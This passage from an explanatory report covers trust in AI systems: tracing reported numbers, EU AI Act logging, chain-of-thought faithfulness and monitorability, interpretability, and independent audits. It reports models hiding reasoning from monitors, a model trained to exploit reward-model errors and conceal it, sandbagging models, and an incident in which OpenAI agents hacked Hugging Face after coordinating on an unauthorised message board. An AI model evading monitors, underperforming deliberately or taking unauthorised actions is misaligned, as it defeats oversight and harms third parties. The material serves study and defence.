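| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was supposed to beat |
| A multiplier of 1.57 for the cost in quantum operations | The time one step took, in seconds |

Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a poor test. It accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker, which compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to it in the files. It then repeats the comparison with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for a reported 0.4583. The result is

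p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as well) / (1 + number of decoys)

If the true number beats all ten decoys, p is 1/11, or about 0.09. The checker certifies a number if p is at most 0.1 and the wording matches closely enough.

Of the 85 numbers the method certified, annotators had traced 78 to the right source. Most of the numbers it did not certify were also properly sourced, so a failure to certify is a reason to look further and not evidence of misconduct. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, accepted nearly all the properly sourced numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. On data that the researchers had not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted were correct.

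The pattern is more certain than the exact percentages, because the sample covers one benchmark and a second annotator labelled only 48 of the numbers. When the first annotator relabelled 20 numbers, a quarter of the labels changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may understate the problem. A number missing from the records wasn't necessarily invented, since an agent may have calculated it without saving it. Tracing a number to the right experiment also doesn't show that the experiment was sound.

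The loan example has the same weakness. To justify the refusal, the bank has to establish that €850 is this applicant's monthly debt payment and that the figure came from the agency's response on that date. Finding the number somewhere in its files would not be enough.

### What EU law requires

The EU AI Act treats systems that assess creditworthiness, and others listed in its Annex III, as high-risk. Its main duties on records and explanations are listed below, with the dates they take effect for Annex III systems.

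| Duty | Article | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime | 12 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers and deployers keep the logs under their control for at least six months | 19 and 26 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers keep technical documentation for ten years | 18 | 2 December 2027 |
| Providers give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request | 21 | 2 December 2027 |
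| Providers investigate serious incidents | 73 | 2 August 2026 |
| Deployers explain certain decisions to the people affected | 86 | 2 August 2026 |

The duties in the first four rows were also due to start in August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026, delayed them to December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by existing EU product laws. Its recitals cite delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

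The applicant was refused in October 2026, so she can already ask the bank to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Mahale doesn't think Article 86 of the AI Act requires the bank to identify the step that caused the refusal. The Act also did not yet oblige the bank to keep the trace that would support a detailed answer, though other laws, including those on financial records, may require it to keep some of the evidence.

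The logging duty will leave gaps even after it takes effect. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. For credit decisions, it requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, and the provider largely decides how detailed they are. The European Commission has asked standards bodies to specify the details, but its request refers them back to Article 12. A draft standard on logging was open for comment until 20 August 2026 and may be more specific. Mahale believes many monitoring tools already record enough to reconstruct the sequence of steps, but finds nothing in the Act that requires the information needed to replay them.

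Older systems may be exempt from the duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirements will apply to Annex III systems already on the market by 2 December 2027 only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards. Systems for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Coding harnesses can change several times a week, so whether an older one stays exempt will depend largely on which updates count as substantial.

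### Privacy, volume and retention

A more detailed trace can be used to answer more questions, but it also reveals information about more people. The loan trace contains the applicant's pay, her debts and a remark she made about her contract in June. She can use the nine-second timing to challenge the refusal, but the bank can also use it to monitor its loan officer. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends giving each reader only the part needed for a particular purpose. The applicant might see the figures and the policy, while an engineer might see the sequence of steps with names and amounts removed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* adds that the record should distinguish withheld information from information the system never captured.

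Volume is easier to control than it first appears. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation and the software sends the whole history every time, then the contexts in a 100-step run add up to

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5,050,000 tokens

Only 100,000 of those tokens are new, so the software can store each piece once and record which pieces went into each context, and in what order, without losing anything. Capturing every data flow at the platform level produces much more data, which is harder to reduce in this way.

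Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so *aiAuthZ* calculates it from hashes of the records' contents and keeps those hashes in the log after the contents are deleted. An auditor can still verify that a decision was made, when, and with what outcome. But a hash does not hide a simple fact well. Someone who knows the method could discover a salary by hashing every plausible figure until one matched, unless the system had mixed in a secret random value before hashing and later deleted it.

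Once the bank deletes the contents, it can still prove that it refused the loan on 12 October, but not that the credit agency reported €850. Deleting them after six months may be too soon for an applicant who discovers the agency's mistake a year later, but keeping every chat and memory note for ten years would be hard to justify to the people in them. The bank could keep the figures, the policy version and the confirmation for as long as a customer can bring a complaint, and delete the full contexts sooner. It would then have the evidence for most disputes about the data or the rule, but could not test whether the note from June had made a difference.

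## Trust based on stated reasoning and internal workings

A bank's AI assistant said it refused a loan because of the applicant's high debt payments, but the trace can't show whether the refusal was based on those payments or on a note from June about the applicant's contract.

People use the word "explanation" for three different things. A justification gives reasons to think an answer is right, such as "€850 plus €250 is 44% of her pay, and the limit is 40%", which anyone with the figures can check. A report describes what produced the answer, for instance that the model used the debt figure and did not use the note. Researchers make a measurement by examining the numbers inside the network and changing some of them to see how the output changes. A measurement might show that signals related to insecure work pushed the output towards refusal.

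The same sentence can justify an answer and report how the model reached it, so justifications and reports are easy to confuse. "Refused because of high debt payments" would be a sound justification but a misleading report if the model would have recommended approval without the note. Stated reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually determined the answer.

### Checking a justification on its merits

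A justification can be useful without being faithful. A mathematician may guess a theorem and find the proof afterwards, and the proof is still valid. Similarly, the applicant can dispute the €850 without knowing how the model used it. If she brings a letter showing that she has repaid the loan, the officer should overrule the assistant even if it is right 99% of the time, because the letter shows that this case is an exception.

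One can argue that a bank that uses software to decide on loans owes its customers only sound stated reasons, applied to everyone. People hold a loan officer who decides without software to the same standard, and they don't try to read her mind.

An unfaithful justification can support the decision it accompanies, but it gives little idea of what the system will do next. Suppose a bank leaves debt ratios between 35% and 45% to judgement, and its AI assistant recommends refusing loan applicants from one district at 37% but applicants from another only at 43%. Each refusal can come with a reason that looks acceptable on its own. The bank can discover the pattern by comparing many decisions, without looking inside the model, but only after it has treated some people unfairly. A faithful report would have mentioned the district at the first refusal.

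### What explanations do to people's reliance

A good explanation should lead people to accept more of a system's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones. An explanation that leads them to accept more of both is merely persuasive, and whether it helps depends on how often the system is right.

Take yes-or-no questions on which a person and an AI system disagree, so that exactly one of them is right. Let a be the share on which the system is right, r the probability that the person gives way when it is right, and w the probability that they give way when it is wrong. Then

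share of final answers that are right = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − w)

If an explanation raises r and w by the same amount Δ, this share changes by aΔ − (1 − a)Δ, or (2a − 1)Δ. The explanation therefore increases the share if the system is right in more than half of the disagreements, and reduces it if the system is right in fewer than half. The figures below are invented.

| Explanation | Gives way when the system is right | Gives way when it is wrong | Final answers right if a = 80% | Final answers right if a = 40% |
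|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Persuasive | 80% | 60% | 72% | 56% |
| Easy to check | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |

The third experiment by Jones and colleagues partly tests this. In it, the advisor ended by disputing a correct answer, and w was 25 percentage points higher for a conversation than for a single message. There is no matching figure for r because the advisor was always wrong on that final question.

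In the studies Buijsman reviewed, the few explanations that reduced overreliance made the answer easier to check. A link to the credit agency's entry for the €850 would probably help the loan officer more than a well-written paragraph about prudent lending.

### Planting a hint

Nobody can tell whether reasoning is faithful just by reading it. Researchers get around this by supplying a cause themselves and then looking for it in the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Anthropic did this in 2025 with two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, adapted the design for 12 models with published weights. The test has four steps:

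1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. Count the hint as influential only if the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. In those cases, check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The result is

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

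In Anthropic's study, the rate was 25% for Claude and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In Young's study, it ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and was 69.7% over all 10,276 influenced answers. It also varied a good deal with the kind of hint.

| What the hint claimed | Influenced answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
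| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags attached to the question list this answer as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Models disclosed hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that applied social pressure. Social pressure is probably more common in everyday use, where people often mention what they or an expert already think. A sixth hint, which moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, influenced only 186 answers, and Young left it out of these rates.

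DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate rose from 39% to 74.8%, so the difference between the studies doesn't show that models became much more faithful. Young's suggested explanations are that the newer hints were more explicit, that the company serving the model may have updated it, and that the newer judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement.

The choice of judge also affects the results within Young's study. The main results come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the stated reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. Reasoning that mentions the professor but presents the same answer as reached on scientific grounds would pass the word search but could fail Claude's stricter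 test. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under one method and seventh under the other.

Chance can also distort the rate. Young asked each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose that rerunning the questions without a hint would change 5% of answers, and that a third of those changes would land on the hinted option. Over the 5,976 runs with the hint about an earlier conversation, that would account for about 100 of the 650 "influenced" answers. A model cannot truthfully acknowledge the influence of a hint that had no effect, so these cases would make it look less faithful than it is. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, reduces the problem by using open-ended questions, where a model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance, and by including only questions that the model answers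 correctly without the hint.

Users often can't see the reasoning, so they don't learn about a hint that is mentioned only there. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. However, the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply with just a letter would leave out the hint along with everything else.

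How often a model's stated reasoning acknowledges the hints it was given varies with the test. Young cites a test by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the rate also varies with where and how the tester delivers the hint. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and its faithfulness. Training can also produce behaviour that a model's stated reasoning rarely mentions. When Anthropic's training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

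### Unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests whether models give unfaithful reasoning even without artificially planted hints, by looking for contradictions in their answers to standard questions. A model might answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with different supporting steps each time. Both sets of steps may look sensible, but something other than the facts must have led the model to answer "yes" in at least one case. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were not entirely faithful.

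Reasoning can also mislead by omission. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) changed details of ordinary prompts to find out what a model's behaviour depends on. It found cases where the chain of thought made no false claim about the cause but left out so much that nobody could have predicted the model's action from it.

Another kind of test changes the reasoning instead of the question. Researchers cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake, then let the model finish. If the answer stays the same, the written steps probably did not determine it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models sometimes keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. It also cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model cannot get the answer right without it, which is the main reason some researchers still regard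 written reasoning as valuable evidence.

### Why readable reasoning could help overseers

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a joint paper by 41 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, proposes using an automated monitor to read a model's reasoning. The monitor would flag signs of harmful intent so that people can block or review the action. This can work even if the reasoning is incomplete, as long as it contains the warning signs. Models that misbehave have often written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning.

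A model might write out its reasoning because it has to or because it tends to. Necessity is the stronger ground for trust, and it arises from how these networks are built. A transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, processes text through a stack of layers, and information moves only upwards. A result from the top of the stack can return to the bottom only if the model writes it as text, which then becomes part of the next input. A model with 100 layers can therefore carry out at most 100 layer steps in sequence before it writes anything. If it first writes 1,000 word fragments, it can carry out up to about 100,000. On tasks that need a long chain of steps, the model must therefore do some of the work in text, which people can usually understand.

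The harmful part of the reasoning may still be hidden. A model could do it within its layers and write down only the harmless part, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore warn that harmless-looking reasoning is not strong evidence of safety when the task doesn't require thinking in writing.

They also describe four ways in which developers could lose this source of evidence:

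- Training that rewards only correct results, on a much larger scale, may let the text drift away from readable English.
- Training the reasoning itself to look safe or be shorter may make it less faithful.
- Training the final answers to please people may indirectly reshape the reasoning, because the same network writes both.
- New designs may let models carry out long chains of reasoning without writing anything.

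Korbak and colleagues advise developers to measure how well monitors can read each model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them before release. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an easy-to-run partial measure, in which a language model scores reasoning for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the steps needed to reach the answer). Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show the reasoning to users. Showing it could let users report problems, but companies might then train the reasoning to look good to avoid embarrassment.

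### What has happened since the joint paper

Early results were encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models were poor at shaping their reasoning when asked, which suggested they would also struggle to hide things from a monitor.

By September, the outlook had changed. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers thought OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, did less of its reasoning in visible text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had co-written the 2025 paper, warned against a race toward models that cannot be monitored. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety overview that models of this class could evade its monitors in adversarial tests, mostly when testers had instructed them to. The company had seen no sign of messages hidden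 in ordinary text, and overall it found Astra less likely to break safety rules than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card for the next version reports that the model was even better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November, looks for the causes. It tracks how well models do without written reasoning and how well they can control the reasoning they write. Performance without written reasoning improves as a model's perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text:

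perplexity = e^(average surprise per word fragment)

A model that always gives the correct next fragment a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable, so visible reasoning may be lost as a side effect of ordinary progress. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase control over the reasoning. OpenAI calls its two measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

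The design of the network matters too. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 5 December 2026) mentions a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times. Four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 sequential steps before the model wrote anything. If the report is right, this design is an example of the fourth danger on Korbak and colleagues' list. The post adds that OpenAI and Anthropic are discussing moving beyond chain-of-thought monitoring.

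The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training models to write informative reasoning improved monitoring, whether or not their reasoning had previously become less informative. It is not yet known whether the improvement survives further training or a model's attempts to evade the monitor. For now, detecting a plan to cause harm is still important, but the absence of a detected plan provides less reassurance with each new generation of models.

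### Tracing a computation inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to study the network directly instead of relying on a model's written account of its reasoning. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. A single artificial neuron usually takes part in many unrelated jobs, which makes its activity hard to interpret, so the researchers had to deal with this problem first.

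The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* sets out the method in full. Researchers first train a replacement for part of the network. It imitates the original but is built from 30 million "features", only a few of which are active at a time. They label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, such as texts about Texas. For a given prompt, they calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to others and to the output, remove the minor contributions and group similar features. This produces a diagram of the main steps from prompt to output.

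The diagram describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers test it by suppressing or adding features in the original model. When Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the diagram showed a step from Dallas to Texas and another from Texas to Austin. Swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step.

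A model's account of its reasoning can differ from its actual computation. Claude correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it described the method taught at school, in which you add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Lindsey and colleagues found that it had instead used two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at around 92. The other used something like a memorised table to determine that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

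Claude's account justifies its answer, since anyone can follow the steps and confirm the sum, but it misreports how Claude reached that answer. Lindsey and colleagues think this is because the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Unlike the account, the measurement also showed that the feature for adding 6 and 9 was active in texts with no visible sum, including a citation where the model had to predict the year of a journal's 36th volume. Replacing that feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

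Measuring a model's internal workings can also support its answer. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances. The prompt did not name pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features representing it were active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed those features, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of its other candidate diagnosis, bile duct disorders. The original answer therefore depended on a medically sensible step. The researchers stress that one textbook case is no reason to trust the model's medical answers without an expert.

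### How much of a model's behaviour researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough judgement about one model in 2025, and it does not mean that they understood a quarter of the model's behaviour. Even the successful diagrams captured only a small fraction of what the network was doing. The method does not explain how the model moves information between words, and it adds correction terms, which nobody can interpret, wherever the replacement model differs from the original. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the work, states that developers don't understand how models do most of what they do.

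Newer evidence gives little reason to raise the estimate much. *Would this change your answer?* tested explanations against what a small model, Qwen3-8B, did after a change to the prompt. It found no improvement from interpretability tools, whether or not the model wrote out its reasoning. Larger models and better tools might give a different result.

Methods that explain only part of a network can still answer a narrow question. In the loan case, researchers could look for features related to insecure work, suppress them and see whether the recommendation changed. But a bank that rents its model has no access to those features, so it would have to rely on the developer or on an auditor to whom the developer had given access. Without that help, the bank can only rerun the model and compare the results with the reason the assistant gave.

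## Trust based on independent audits

People often rely on checks they can't carry out themselves. They trust lifts and company accounts without examining the cables or the figures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard.

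An audit needs five parts. In the invented example below, a vendor has told a bank that its loan assistant ignores the applicant's district.

| Part | In the loan example | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Changing only the district on an application doesn't change the recommendation | There is nothing to check |
| Standard | The recommendation may change in at most 1 pair of applications in 1,000 | The vendor can call any result acceptable |
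| Evidence | 3,000 pairs, run through the configuration the bank uses | The report repeats what the vendor said |
| Independent examiner | A firm that chooses the pairs itself and sells the vendor nothing else | The vendor marks its own work |
| Consequence | The bank stops using the assistant if it fails | A failed audit changes nothing |

The value of a pass depends on how likely the auditor was to report a fault if there was one. Suppose the bank puts the chance of a serious fault at 20% before the audit, and the auditor never fails a sound system. If the auditor would report a real fault with probability s, then

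chance of a fault after a pass = 0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8)

The chance falls to about 2.4% if s is 90%, but only to 11% if s is 50%. If s is zero, no system can fail the audit, so the chance stays at 20% and passing gives no reason for trust.

### Published behaviour rules

For general assistants, the most detailed claims come from documents in which developers describe how their models should behave. OpenAI has published a Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The Model Spec gives priority to OpenAI's rules, then to instructions from the company building a product on the model, then to the user's. It also includes examples of better and worse replies. Anthropic's constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the company's reasons and leaves room for judgement.

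Specific rules are easier to audit than general ones. According to the constitution, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, even if the product builder has given it a human name. An auditor can ask the question in 1,000 ways under 50 system prompts and count the denials. To audit a rule that Claude should be genuinely helpful, someone must first decide what counts as help with a given task.

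Published rules can also let critics check a complaint about a model against a stated standard. When the GPT-4o update began flattering users in April 2025, the Model Spec already told models not to be sycophantic, so critics could point to a broken rule. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against the developers' own published statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. It used each developer's own models as judges, so a rival's stricter reading of the rules can't explain the gaps.

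These documents say little about how a company protects its models from theft, uses them internally or decides whether one is ready for release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine those matters too, and list four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction.

### What the auditor can see

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
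|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Sending inputs and reading outputs | Failures that no test happened to trigger |
| The model's internals | Reading and changing internal signals, and training the model further | What the developer knew and why it made its choices |
| Documents and staff | Reading test results and incident reports, and asking people about them | Whether the system behaves as the documents describe |

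Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that querying a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. The main difficulty is guessing which inputs will cause trouble. Suppose a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains one particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and trying 1,000 a second would take about 4,000 years. An auditor with access to the model's internals can calculate how small changes to the input would move the output towards a chosen failure, and use that to guide the search. Further training can also bring out abilities that earlier training suppressed but did not remove.

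*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit because it provides direct evidence about the system, works with any design and carries less risk than stronger forms of access. The paper goes too far in claiming that query results are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. A tester may reach a different configuration from the one customers use, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since query access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

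Auditors need to talk to a company's staff even when they have its documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. He thinks auditors mainly need access to staff, and that an audit team needs an expert to match each role in the development team. Engineers can show auditors which test reports matter, but they can also steer them away from important ones.

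### A search for a hidden objective

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic tested how much access helps auditors. The researchers trained a version of Claude to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score responses during training. They first gave it documents about 52 invented errors, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then rewarded it for exploiting most of these errors and trained it not to reveal that it was doing so. The model also exploited errors they had never rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

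Four teams who knew none of this had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had access to its internals and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included examining internal features, searching the training data and trying to provoke unusual behaviour. The fourth team could only send queries and did not find the objective.

This supports Casper and colleagues, but one team's failure is weak evidence. That team also lacked access to both the model's internals and the training data, so the result can't show which mattered more. The training data contained documents describing the errors the model exploited. A developer's real training data is far larger and might contain no such documents if the objective arose by accident.

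Later results were more mixed. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an automated investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling findings from many attempts raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026) gave an automated investigator 56 models with planted behaviours that they did not disclose when asked. The investigator did best with tools that sent the models varied prompts, not with tools for examining their internals. Internal access may therefore be of little use to an auditor who lacks the skill to use it.

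*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) studied models that hide what they can do. One group of researchers altered five models, making some of them deliberately underperform under certain conditions, and another group tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests based on querying the models failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Methods based on the models' internal signals were more promising but also raised false alarms. Training a model on a single correct demonstration restored full performance, but it can also improve a model that wasn't hiding anything.

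In the formula for the value of a pass, better access raises s, but these experiments give no reason to set it near 100%.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. Brundage founded the institute AVERI to promote independent audits.

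| Level | What the auditor relies on and examines | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on the company's information and mainly examines a particular system | The best existing practice; the proposed baseline |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
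| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and checks more claims directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Has enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The proposal covers the whole company because harm can come from a model that customers never use, for instance if someone steals it or it causes damage inside the company. Covering the whole company makes the audit slower and more expensive. An audit also needs standards, and in September 2026 Krywko found that there were none for what a rigorous AI audit involves. That month, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a joint body to test models before release, as Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*.

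Some of the proposal's many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems or insure against their failures, so they could gain from the demand it would create. This is the kind of interest they want auditors to disclose, though it doesn't make their argument wrong. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance company and employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the institute as mainly a think tank that plans to run some pilot audits.

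The most detailed outside examination since then followed an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two people from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to the opening of the investigators' report, reposted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

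*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation of agents that had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a message board that contained about 1.2 million file fragments. If the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, one person reading full-time would need more than 30 years to finish them. The investigators therefore had AI models do much of the reading, at a cost of roughly $400,000, and acknowledged that these models were often unreliable. If the models misread the evidence, they could miss errors by the agents. People can limit this risk by checking a random sample of the passages that the models labeled harmless.

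The investigators had much deeper access than outside testers usually get, but they examined one incident rather than the whole company, so the investigation met only part of the description of AAL-2. Le Fil IA's *Un audit de trois semaines sur site chez OpenAI* (2026) reports a longer review of OpenAI's internal monitoring that October. The public could read only a summary of that review.

### Proving which model produced an answer

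Even a thorough audit is of little use to a customer whose requests go to a different model from the one audited. Statistical tests can detect some substitutions, but the best of them require a copy of the model. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models. The programme included cryptographic proofs and confidential computing, which can produce signed hardware reports.

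A signed hardware report works in four steps:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes what others need to recognise its signature.
2. When the server starts, the chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, and that software calculates a hash of the model.
3. The customer sends a random number with the request. The server returns the answer with a signed report containing both hashes, the random number and a hash of the answer.
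4. The customer checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in the audit report.

The random number prevents the company from reusing an old report. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential computing slowed most typical requests to a language model by less than 7%, and caused almost no slowdown for large models.

A signed attestation report can be trusted only if the signing key stays secret. In October 2025, *TEE.fail* showed that a device costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract keys that can be used to forge such reports. The attack requires physical access to the server, but the company running the model or the data center's owner has that access, so the requirement offers little protection to someone who distrusts the company.

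A company can use cryptographic proofs to show that a particular model produced its answers, without asking anyone to trust a chip. The company first publishes a commitment to the model, which, like a hash, fixes the model's weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that those weights produced that answer. Checking the proof takes far less work than repeating the calculation, because a false result is very likely to fail a test at a randomly chosen point.

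Matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's work, shows why. Suppose a company claims that multiplying two tables of numbers gives a third:

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], claimed product C = [19 22; 43 51]

The last entry should be 50. A checker can discover the error without multiplying A by B. It picks two random numbers, say 2 and 3, and multiplies B by that pair to get (28, 38). It then multiplies A by this result to get (104, 236). Multiplying C by (2, 3) should give the same pair, but it gives (104, 239). The checker would miss this error only if its second random number were 0. For tables with n rows and columns, the check takes about n² steps, while ordinary multiplication takes about n³. Real proofs combine such tests with methods that hide the model's numbers from the checker.

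Producing a proof takes much more computation than checking one. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) reports that proving one run of a 13-billion-parameter model took up to 15 minutes, although the proof was under 200 kilobytes. At that speed, a company could produce proofs for occasional disputed decisions but not for every reply in a chat.

An auditor who has a copy of the model can use fewer resources by recomputing a random sample of answers. By the 3/n rule, recomputing 300 answers gives about a 95% chance of catching a company that sends 1% of requests to another model. The auditor also has to allow for rounding differences between runs.

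All these methods support only the conclusion that a particular model produced a particular answer from a particular context. They don't show that the model is good, that the credit agency's figure in the context was correct, or that the app displayed the answer unaltered. If the company also includes its system prompt and harness in the hashes, a customer can confirm that the instructions have not changed since the audit without being able to read them.

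### Auditing a system that keeps changing

Checking for a matching hash also shows how easily a certificate can stop applying. If the certificate covers one configuration, changing a single sentence in the system prompt produces a new hash that the certificate doesn't cover. For a harness with five releases a week, an audit that takes three weeks would be about 15 versions out of date on publication. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks.

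In one proposal, each audit finding would state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops holding. Areas that change slowly, such as management, would get a thorough review at regular intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would monitor settings and behaviour continuously. A finding about who may approve a release could then remain valid through dozens of releases, while one about the error rate on hotel claims might lapse at the next release.

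The auditor can also examine how the company makes changes. Anthropic has promised to run broad tests on every change to the system prompt. To check this, an auditor could draw 60 such changes at random from the company's version history and look for the test results. If all 60 have them, the 3/n rule puts the share of untested changes below about 5%. The version history has to come from the system that releases the software, since a list drawn up for the auditor might omit untested changes.

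A company can test an update and still release a bad one, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, so the auditor also needs to know whether the tests would catch a fault. To find out, the auditor could prepare 20 deliberately faulty versions, including one that flatters users and one that forgets its earlier reasoning, and submit them among ordinary changes. If the company's tests stop 12 of them, they have caught 60% of the planted faults, though real faults may be harder to catch. This result would probably stay valid longer than a certificate for any one version, because the company changes its tests less often than its product.

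### DNA software in court

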